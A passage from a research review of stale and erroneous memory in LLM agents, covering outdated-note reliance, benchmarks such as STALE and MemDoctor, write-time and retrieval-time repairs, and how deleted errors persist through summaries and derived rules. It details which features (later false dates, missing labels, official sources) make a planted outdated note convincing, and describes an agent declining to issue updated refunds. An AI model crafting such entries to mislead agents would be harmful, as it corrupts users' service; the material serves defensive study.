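In the Benefit suite, reliance on outdated notes was 0.92 for the smallest model and 0.99–1.00 for the others. Accuracy was 33 to 37 percentage points lower than with no memory. This was close to the largest possible drop, because without the note the models could only guess among three actions and were right 35–37% of the time. A model that could otherwise find the right answer every time would lose nearly all of its accuracy if it relied on outdated notes as much.

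Nothing in this suite's prompt suggested that the note was out of date, so high reliance on it isn't a sign of poor judgment. When Hu and Ramachandran stored both the outdated and the current value, the two larger models almost never chose the outdated one. The two smaller models chose it half the time, the same rate as random choice would produce.

The Safety suite is a better test of judgment. Without memory, the models got at least 98% of these scenarios right, so any large drop after adding an outdated note comes from the note. The researchers began with a plain outdated note and then made it more convincing over three further levels, for instance by giving it a newer date. The table shows reliance on the note at each level.

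| Model | Plain note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The largest model ignored every plain note but followed every note at the highest level, where its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The larger models resisted best at the first level and worst at the next two.

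### Which features make a note convincing

To find out what caused this, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the outdated note: its label, date, source and position. Each feature had two settings, so every scenario had 16 versions, one for each combination. A feature's main effect is the average reliance in the eight versions with its more tempting setting minus the average in the other eight.

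| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the label that marks it as a note | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Dating it later than the current value | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Giving it an official-sounding source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Placing it first instead of last | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

A later date had the largest effect on the two larger models. A difference of one day was enough to produce the effect, and larger differences added little. In a separate test, these models read the dates correctly, which may be why false dates misled them more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights also relied more on notes with later dates, but the reversal in the effect of position didn't appear across them.

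These averages can hide how the factors combine. When the researchers restored the note's label, a one-day difference in date no longer caused the jump. A later date therefore seems to mislead the model most when the entry isn't labeled as a stored note.

Following such an entry is partly reasonable. A model might take an unlabeled entry dated a day after the calendar entry for a later change of room, much as models favored passages with newer date labels when ranking documents. The date is false, but the model cannot check it. Real systems could produce such dates by accident if a program rewrites an old note and gives it today's date.

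The "calendar" was also only text in the prompt. The models couldn't query it again, ask the user or look up when somebody last changed the booking. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones. Hu and Ramachandran tested a mode in which the model reasons before answering, but only in the Benefit suite, where reasoning could not reveal the current value.

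The problem also occurs with documents. When the researchers labeled the same outdated item a document instead of a memory, the smallest model's reliance on it rose from 0.31 to 0.62, while the 8B model's stayed near zero with both labels.

### Changes that the user never announces

In those scenarios, the new value openly contradicts the old one, but people often reveal a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer suggest a bicycle for this week's commute.

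STALE contains 400 such scenarios in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each scenario:

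- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- A misleading question assumes the old fact, for instance by asking for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- A practical request mentions neither fact, such as asking for a commute plan for this week.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second for indirect changes. The last row shows CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system, running on GPT-4o-mini.

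| System | Direct question | Misleading question | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68% |

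Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that a fact had changed when asked about it directly, but it seldom objected when a question assumed the old fact was still true. A direct question identifies the fact to check, whereas the model can complete a request about bicycle maintenance without checking anything.

Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be traveling. Human experts reviewed every scenario, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with human raters in 95.8% of cases. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the test questions and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers, which may have given Gemini some advantage. Newer models have come out since, and they may score higher than 55%.

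### Retrieving the new fact without using it

STALE is difficult partly because systems must find one relevant message in a long history, but they also fail after finding it. When Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in their comparison, its search returned the new information for 68% of practical requests, yet the answer was still wrong in 79% of those cases. For misleading questions, the answer was wrong in 99% of the cases where the search returned the new information.

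LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when the new information arrived. The matching old entry was among the three closest entries in 60.5% of cases, but the system flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and for direct questions the old one ranked first 88% of the time.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found a similar failure in agents that use tools for customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In one kind of task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the customer renegotiates the amount in a later session. The agent must then issue the refund, but the new request doesn't state the amount. A program checks the simulated shop's database, so the agent gets credit only if it issues the correct refund.

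In the pilot, which used GPT-4.1-mini with embedding search, the retrieved notes included the latest value in 55 of the tasks with updated facts. The agent used that value in 30 of them, or 55%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to about 67%.

Agents followed the old value in some, but not all, of the other 25 tasks. Transcripts show that they sometimes averaged the two values or asked which to use. The scoring program also missed some values that agents had used in a different format. A person who checked 100 episodes found seven errors, all cases where the program had recorded a used value as unused.

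A larger follow-up with three models confirmed that embedding search was unreliable for updated facts. Success rates ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the field. Three runs of the same system on customer support scored 45%, 90% and 75%, so a single run could make embedding search look poor or very good. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, completed 75% of the customer-support tasks with embedding search and 100% with the full transcripts of earlier sessions.

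The presence of the old value seems to cause many of the errors. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements, always including the latest fact, and told them that higher numbers were newer. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and 88% for Qwen3 14B. Every error repeated the old value.

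However, many of the old values were true and the new ones were invented. One "update" changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. The models may have favored Beaumarchais because of their training, so the experiment can't separate that preference from a general tendency to rely on outdated facts.

### Checking old entries when new information arrives

CUPMem tries to resolve conflicts between memories before anyone asks a question. It files memories under fixed categories such as health, location and routine. When a new conversation arrives, a language model extracts anything that may have changed. The program then collects old entries from the same category, from other categories that the change might affect, and from a general search. For example, if a user breaks a leg, it checks their commuting habits as well as their health.

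A language model decides whether to keep each of these old entries, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. When answering questions later, the system treats only active entries as current. It can use stale entries as history, and an "unknown" mark prevents it from using the old value as the current one.

This worked well for direct and misleading questions, but CUPMem handled only 32% and 43% of practical requests correctly. To reject a plan for daily cycling, the model only needs to know that the user no longer cycles, but to plan a commute, it must also work out what someone with a broken leg can do. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and a stronger model might do better with the same memories, but Chao and colleagues didn't test this. CUPMem also needs its categories defined in advance and cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

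Simpler methods can handle openly stated changes. Mishra and Mishra tested a fact store that overwrites old facts and a summary that a language model rewrites after every session. In the follow-up to their pilot, agents completed 70–100% of the tasks involving updated facts with the fact store and 80–100% with the summary. In the pilot, combining the fact store with embedding search did worse than the fact store alone because the search retrieved the old values.

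Replaying the full transcripts of earlier sessions worked every time in the follow-up, because the agent could see the order of events. But it was expensive. Mishra and Mishra found that it improved success only about 26–37% as much per added dollar as the best method in each field.

All the write-time methods depend on the program correctly interpreting what it stores. When Mishra and Mishra replaced handwritten extraction rules with a language model, success on computer-operations tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%. Yadav's supersession rule had a similar weakness with free-form prose. A mistake at this stage can also spread to later notes and tasks.

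Training may improve how a model maintains its notes. *Supersede* (2026) reports that training on updated facts nearly doubled a small open model's accuracy on new examples, while neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap.

### Resolving the conflict after retrieval

If both versions remain in the store, the system can still choose between them before the model answers. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) gives each retrieved memory a priority score:

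P = α · team + β · valid + γ · time

"Team" is 1 for a shared team memory and 0 otherwise, "valid" is 1 if the system still considers the entry valid, and "time" is higher for entries maintained more recently. The weights α, β and γ are positive. If two memories contradict each other, the system keeps the one with the higher score. The rule helps only if something has already marked the old entry invalid or its maintenance date is older than the new one's.

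Hu and Ramachandran compared adding the correct source and date to both entries with removing the outdated one. With neither change, the four models chose the right action 37–49% of the time. Adding sources and dates raised accuracy to 72–79% for the two smaller models and 90–95% for the two larger ones. Removing the outdated entry raised it to 95–100% for all four. The researchers knew which entry to remove, so this last result shows the most that a write-time check could achieve.

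Instructions were less effective. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them rely more on the old note. Marking the current entry as authoritative lowered the larger models' reliance on the old note by 0.33 to 0.42 but hardly helped the smaller ones.

Another method, described in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), has a language model list the candidate facts in the retrieved text, then uses a separate step to apply the rule for choosing among them. This raised accuracy on simple questions about updated facts by 10.8 percentage points on average. Changing only what applied the rule added 2 points, so most of the gain probably came from splitting the task. The method didn't help on LongMemEval, which tests chat assistants' memory and has fewer explicit version numbers.

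These remedies are hard to rank. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of memory systems vary both how a system resolves conflicts and how it presents the result, so a better score could come from either change.

### Checking a memory before acting on it

Write-time and retrieval-time remedies can use only information that has reached the store. If the airline changes its baggage rules and nobody tells the agent, the agent has to check the rules again. Asking the model whether its note is still correct is a poor substitute, since *ERRAND* (2026) cites several studies in which models approved too much of their own knowledge.

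*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tested whether agents check the memories that have become outdated. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each inherited six notes and could check the records behind two of them. One note warned against repeating a discount that had hurt customer retention, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. The agents checked that note in only about one run in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated warning.

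When an agent chose to check the outdated note, all 32 decisions agreed with the current record. When the experiment used one of the two checks on that note, 145 of 150 decisions agreed. These models could therefore use the new information once they saw it, but they were weak at choosing what to check.

Showing the date of the latest record beside each note didn't measurably help. In a later test, an instruction to check notes that limit one of the agent's possible actions raised correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The test suited this instruction because only three notes stated a limit, and the outdated note was one of them. An agent with hundreds of such notes would need a better way to choose which ones to check.

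The cost of a mistake is one way to choose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that a check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose a stored address has a 10% chance of being outdated, a check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time, and passing the order to an employee costs $10. With these invented figures, the expected costs are:

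| Loss if the parcel goes to the old address | Ship without checking | Check first | Pass to an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $10 |
| $200 | $20 | $3.40 | $10 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $11 | $10 |

The agent should ship the $5 parcel, check the address for the $200 parcel and pass the $5,000 order straight to an employee. Even if a check confirmed the address, there would still be a 0.6% chance that it was outdated. For the $5,000 order, that is an expected loss of about $29, more than the employee costs. The memory is the same in all three cases, so a score based on the memory alone could not produce all three decisions.

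Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a program called AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent's plan and its tools. On ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, memory errors led to harmful actions in 67% of cases when the agent never checked, 24% when it checked everything and none with AMV-Guard. Some 7% of runs with AMV-Guard still caused harm when mistakes in the agent's own planning were counted. AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44% of cases, though agents completed slightly more tasks with it than without checks.

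A reduced version did less well on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. Harmful actions fell from 19% to 8%, but completed tasks also fell, from 35.5% to 28%. The simulators defined how serious each kind of mistake was, while a real shop would have to estimate this itself.

### What a test of frontier agents would have to show

These studies cover small models facing explicit contradictions and frontier models using scripted records, but leave a gap between the two. An experiment could fill it by having a current agent write its own notes over several sessions, then changing some of the facts behind them. The agent would have to call a tool to see the current values. In some runs no facts would change, to identify agents that distrust every note.

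An agent's low reliance on outdated notes would be convincing only if it also kept using valid notes and completed about as many tasks as an agent that always looked up the current value. The result should also hold when the old note has a misleadingly recent date, when the user reveals the change only indirectly, and when the agent can make only a few checks. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred that its tools might have changed and cleared its old notes about them, but one run doesn't show how often a model does this.

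Researchers would need to know where each failure began. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* tests conflicting memories in two versions, one with a correct set of memories and one with whatever a memory system extracts from the conversations. Comparing the results separates poor reasoning from poor storage. In an agent test, researchers could also check the tool log to see whether the agent looked up the current value before it acted.

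Scoring must allow for agents that remember the new value but have a good reason not to act on it. Given the full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of Mishra and Mishra's customer-support tasks in which facts had been updated. It quoted the latest refund amounts but declined to pay some of them because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claims.

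## Can an error be removed once an agent has stored it?

When somebody discovers that a note in an agent's memory is wrong, the obvious remedy is to delete it. This may not be enough if the agent has already acted on the note, because its later records and summaries may contain the same error. Suppose the shop's agent reads the old refund page in September, two months after the 60-day rule took effect:

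| Date | What happens | What the agent stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The agent reads the old page | "Refund limit: 30 days" |
| 19 September | A customer wants to return a lamp bought 45 days ago. The agent retrieves the note and refuses | "Refused lamp return, 45 days, too late" |
| 30 September | The agent summarizes the month's work | "Refuse returns after 30 days" |
| 2 October | An employee deletes the note of 1 September | Nothing |
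| 6 October | A customer wants to return a chair bought 40 days ago. The agent retrieves the summary and refuses | "Refused chair return, 40 days, too late" |

If the employee had also deleted the summary, the record about the lamp would have remained. That record is accurate, since the agent did refuse the return, so a program that looks for false statements would not flag it. But a model can still infer from it that 45 days is too late and write a new rule saying so.

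*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes incomplete deletion as a common gap. Many systems "forget" by ranking old entries lower, which leaves them in the store. Others let a user delete an entry but keep the summaries made from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) deletes a source record, keeps an earlier summary and checks whether a model can still recover the information. When the test also removed everything derived from the source, the model recovered nothing. This result was close to guaranteed because the test had a complete record of each entry's origins.

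### Following a planted error to the answer

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an assistant's memory and traced how they affected its answers. The assistant, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, stored a record of each turn in conversations that included text and images, and merged records about the same thing. The researchers picked questions it answered correctly, then changed the relevant records. In a "distortion", they replaced the needed fact with a plausible wrong one.

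Replaying a conversation can change later answers by chance. The researchers therefore ran most cases a second time with a control edit that only reordered the sentences in the same records. They measured the harm as:

excess failures = share wrong after the error − share wrong after the control edit

| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control edit |
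|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact (distortion) | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| Missing fact | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |
| Fact lost in a merge | 11 | 73% | 45% | 0% |
| Image and its description removed | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). The last two rows have too few cases for more than a rough estimate. Later merges corrected about a fifth of the distortions. The assistant quoted a distorted record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, so those answers would have looked well supported to anyone checking them against the memory.

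The harm depended heavily on what else was in the store. Distortions raised failures by 68 points when nothing else supported the right answer, and by 10 points when another record or image did. Both figures come from parts of the same 133 cases, so they are less certain than the overall figure. They suggest that the employee who deletes the 30-day note should also store the 60-day rule. The agent could still answer wrongly, since Poikarayil and colleagues found that models sometimes choose an old value even when the current one is beside it.

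Jiang and colleagues also had a model look for errors in its own memory. After answering, it lists the facts the answer needs and checks whether the retrieved records contain them. If any are missing, it searches lower-ranked records and then earlier versions of each record. If it still can't find a fact, or every version has it wrong, it rewrites the record from the original conversation. It accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the evidence in memory.

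A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 72.7% of 1,711 questions correctly before these repairs and 75.6% afterwards. Of the 467 answers that had been wrong, 94 became right, while 44 of the 1,244 right answers became wrong. In tests on the planted errors, however, the larger model detected no error in two thirds of the distortions. When told that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the mistake to how it had answered rather than to the record, because the record seemed to support the answer. Jiang and colleagues expect that correcting an error repeated throughout a memory will require evidence from outside that memory.

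### Repairing the memory or the conversation

An error can also return through the user. If an assistant tells a customer that the limit is 30 days, the customer's next question may assume that this is true. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated this route from the one through memory. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns about matters such as a user's plans, preferences and routines. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's reply with a correct version or a wrong one that differed in a single fact. They passed the reply separately to the program that updates the memory and to a model playing the user, which gave four versions of each conversation:

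| Version | Reply given to the memory program | Reply given to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | Correct |
| Memory only | Wrong | Correct |
| Question only | Correct | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

Each version then continued on its own for 12 turns. Let Y be the share of conversations in which the error appears at a given turn. The researchers calculated:

memory effect = Y(memory only) − Y(clean)

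question effect = Y(question only) − Y(clean)

interaction = Y(both) − Y(memory only) − Y(question only) + Y(clean)

In an invented example, the error appears in 2% of clean conversations, 40% of those with the wrong memory, 12% of those with the wrong question and 44% of those with both. The memory effect is then 38 points, the question effect 10 points and the interaction −6 points. A negative interaction means that the two routes often produce the error in the same conversations.

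In the experiment, the error soon became rare in ordinary replies. One turn after the wrong reply, an error that entered by both routes raised the error rate by 58 points for a Qwen model and 64 points for an OLMo model. After 12 turns, the increases were 4 and 7 points. But the error often remained in memory, and a direct question could still bring it out. The memory route generally had the larger and longer-lasting effect. An error also lasted longer when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry than when it kept rewriting a single memory.

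The researchers then tested repairs on the Qwen model by restoring the memory, the conversation or both to the clean version shortly after the error. After each repair, they measured how much more often direct questions produced the error than in a clean conversation.

| What they restored | Remaining increase in errors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
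| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Restoring only the conversation left the wrong fact in the store, where the model could use it in later replies. Restoring only the memory removed the fact from the store, but the model could still pick up the error from earlier turns of the conversation.

The comparison probably favors memory repair, because Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations in which the wrong reply had entered the memory. Their repair also used a clean copy of the memory from a parallel conversation, which a real operator wouldn't have. The closest substitute would be a backup from before the error, but restoring it would also remove everything the agent had learned since. Both models were small, with 7 billion weights.

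### Repeating past work

Some agents store finished tasks and use them as examples for new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following".

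This helps if the stored work was right. If it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may store the result as another example. Deleting the original example would leave that copy in place. The researchers compared four rules for deciding what to store:

| What the agent added to its starting examples | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
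| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only tasks done correctly | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every task did worse than agents that stored nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. Checking tasks against the right answers worked best, but agents in real use often have no answers to check against. Filtering tasks by a language model's approval worked less well, and the driving agent did worse with this filter than with no new examples. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini.

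### Errors that survive rewriting

Other agents keep a running summary and rewrite it after every step. An operator then has no separate entry to delete. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, describe each update as:

p(t) = f(g, p(t−1), a(t−1), o(t))

Here p(t) is the new summary, g is the current subtask, p(t−1) is the previous summary, a(t−1) is the last action, and o(t) is the current observation. A false claim in the previous summary can pass into the new one without new evidence. Choi and colleagues call this "self-consistency bias".

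In one run, the summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, which remained through several more updates even though the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. The location later became wrong again. The researchers chose this run after seeing it, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

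Choi and colleagues also tried training the model to react less to changes in the previous summary. They altered that summary and calculated a ratio:

ρ = change in the new summary's internal representation / change in the previous summary

Training penalized ratios above 1 so that an error in one summary would have less effect on the next. The average score on new science tasks rose from 45.2 to 48.6. Training the model to predict rewards raised it slightly more, to 49.0. The researchers measured only task scores in this comparison, so neither result shows that fewer errors survived. A model that relied less on its old summary could also lose true facts.

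Rewriting can even introduce errors into a memory built from correct information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without memory and had it write general lessons from them. When the model revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 53% after ten rounds. It stayed at 100% when the model wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once.

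Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline in newer agents that had full control of their memories. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, 80% at its best with memory and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40%, 58% and 48% respectively, so it still did better with memory than without it. An agent can rebuild faulty lessons only if it has kept the original records.

### Keeping records and discarding rules

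In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose keeping an agent's original records but not storing the rules it draws from them, such as "refuse returns after 30 days". Each record contains a task, the agent's actions and the outcome. They describe a cycle called "error reproduction", in which a faulty rule influences the agent's actions, the agent stores a record of those actions, and a model later draws the same faulty rule from that record.

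If D is the set of stored rules that descend from a faulty one, and an operator deletes the set R, the descendants that remain are:

D after deletion = D \ R

The backslash means "without". Deleting only the original rule therefore leaves every descendant in place, along with the raw records. Wang and colleagues also break down the probability that an agent stores a new faulty rule by this route:

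P = q · α · η

The probability that the records used to write a rule include one made under a faulty rule is q. The probability that the new rule is then faulty is α, and the probability that the agent stores it is η. With invented values of q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.8, their product P is 0.16. Deleting the old faulty rule doesn't immediately lower q, because the records made under it remain.

Their design, Anti-Persistence, never stores a rule, which makes P zero. For each task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or has a model turn them into guidance. The guidance can be a pattern of actions, a broader strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent discards it after the task. To choose among these four options, a program scores each one on similar past tasks:

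score = average reward + 0.5 · √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks found, and n is the number of those in which the agent used the option. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if writing the guidance took an extra model call. The second term gives a higher score to options the agent has tried less often. With ten similar tasks, an option used twice with an average reward of 0.65 scores 1.19, while one used four times with an average of 0.80 scores 1.18.

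Wang and colleagues tested the design on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table gives success rates on new tasks after ten rounds of learning.

| Model and test | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 42% | 43% | 33% | 55% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 45% | 37% | 35% | 46% |
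| Llama 4 Scout, science | 20% | 19% | 7% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 84% | 85% | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 51% | 38% | 47% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 44% | 34% | 36% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B, chores | 96% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 48% | 45% | 51% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 52% | 47% | 56% | 54% |
| Average | 54% | 49% | 49% | 60% |

Anti-Persistence had the best result in seven of the nine settings. Both exceptions were with Gemma. On the science tasks, storing records and rules together scored two points higher, which is a small difference compared with the variation between runs. On the chores, an older method called Reflexion, in which the agent writes comments on its failures, scored 98.0% compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. Anti-Persistence used slightly fewer model calls on average than the other three memory designs.

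In a more direct comparison, agents generated guidance in the same way, then either stored or discarded it. Those that discarded it scored 3 to 28 points higher in all four settings tested. This supports the design, but it doesn't show that the other agents did worse because they reproduced stored errors. They could also have done worse because they reused guidance on tasks it didn't fit.

The evidence that errors reproduce is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on tasks where it didn't. In most of six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 points. But a rule used mainly on hard tasks would be flagged even if it was sound, and its descendants would probably be used on hard tasks as well. The paper gives no group sizes for this comparison,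 and the researchers did not recheck the figures against the detailed logs.

Discarding an agent's stored guidance doesn't remove every trace of an error, because the agent keeps records of what it did under that guidance. It also discards correct rules. In a small test of 30 tasks in simulated apps, an agent succeeded on 40% with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong ones. Losing the correct rules in that test would have lowered its success rate more than keeping the wrong ones.

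### Deleting the descendants too

An operator who stores rules and summaries could delete everything derived from a faulty entry. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that this is necessary to stop deleted content from reappearing, and proposes tracking which messages each new message drew on. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) instead withdraws the affected entries and tries to repair them, so the agent doesn't permanently lose whatever else they contained.

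Complete deletion can destroy a great deal. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counts every item the model had in view when it wrote an entry as a possible source. On that cautious rule, an entry had 167 original conversation turns behind it on average. Forgetting a random 1% of the turns removed 75% of all derived entries. If f is the number of source turns and p is the share of turns forgotten, an entry survives with a probability of about:

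(1 − p)^f

If 1% of turns are forgotten, an entry derived from 100 source turns has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of keeping all its sources. With four source turns, the chance is 96%. The paper therefore recommends showing the model fewer turns when it writes an entry. In one test, this cut the average number of source turns from 126 to 4 and the share of derived entries lost from 64% to 4%. The shop could apply this by having its agent write a short summary for each customer instead of one for the whole month.

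Without a record of sources, the operator has to search for descendants, and some are hard to find. In *MemCut* (2026), facts that depend on a chain of relations between people and firms were usually the easiest to recover after a cleanup. The relevant entries named the right people and firms but were worded differently from the deletion request, so the search may have missed them. In the refund example, a search for "30 days" could miss the record about the lamp, which mentions only 45 days. How reliably deletion spreads through real memory systems is still an open question, according to the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026).

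### Errors that have spread in public

Public sources can also preserve errors. When a journal retracts a paper, it marks the paper, but reviews and web pages that relied on it may stay unchanged. An assistant that retrieves one of them may never retrieve the retraction notice. A chatbot's mistake can also end up on a web page that another chatbot cites. The second chatbot may then treat the copy as independent support, much as models gave weight to repeated tables in Schuster and colleagues' tests.

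The memory experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers controlled what went into each store. Full Fact came closer by checking chatbots, but it didn't trace where the remaining errors came from. On the web, nobody has a complete record of which pages drew on which others. An assistant could still check whether the papers behind a claim have been retracted before relying on a page that cites them.

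### A long-run deletion experiment

Xiao and colleagues followed errors for only 12 turns, and Wang and colleagues didn't delete a known error and track what remained. A longer experiment could follow an error for more turns, then delete it and track what remained. Researchers would plant one wrong rule in an agent's memory, have the agent carry out several hundred tasks for an invented shop, and log the sources of every later memory entry. Matching runs would start with the correct rule.

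After 1, 20 or 200 tasks, the researchers would copy the whole store and continue each copy with the same new tasks. In one copy they would change nothing. In the others they would delete only the planted rule, delete it with all its recorded descendants, or replace it with a correction. They could then calculate how much of the error survived each repair:

survival = (w(repair) − w(clean)) / (w(none) − w(clean))

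Survival is the fraction of the planted rule's effect that remains after the repair. Here w is the share of decisions that follow the wrong rule. Suppose w is 40% with no repair, 16% after deleting the planted rule and 2% in the clean runs. Subtracting the clean rate leaves an effect of 38 percentage points before the deletion and 14 after it, so survival is 14/38, or 37%.

To find out why the error survived, the researchers would let some copies of the agent write new entries after the deletion and stop others from doing so. If the error was equally common in both groups, the entries derived from it before the deletion would be enough to explain its survival. If it faded only in the copies that couldn't write, the agent would be reproducing it in new entries. This would test the cause directly, which Wang and colleagues' comparison of flagged rules can't do.

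The researchers should also test the agent on the shop's other rules, since a repair that wiped most of the memory would score well if they only measured whether the error survived. They should compare raw records, stored rules and running summaries, and let the agent look up the real policy in some runs. A version for public sources could use a fixed collection of papers in which one has been retracted and the papers citing it have not changed.
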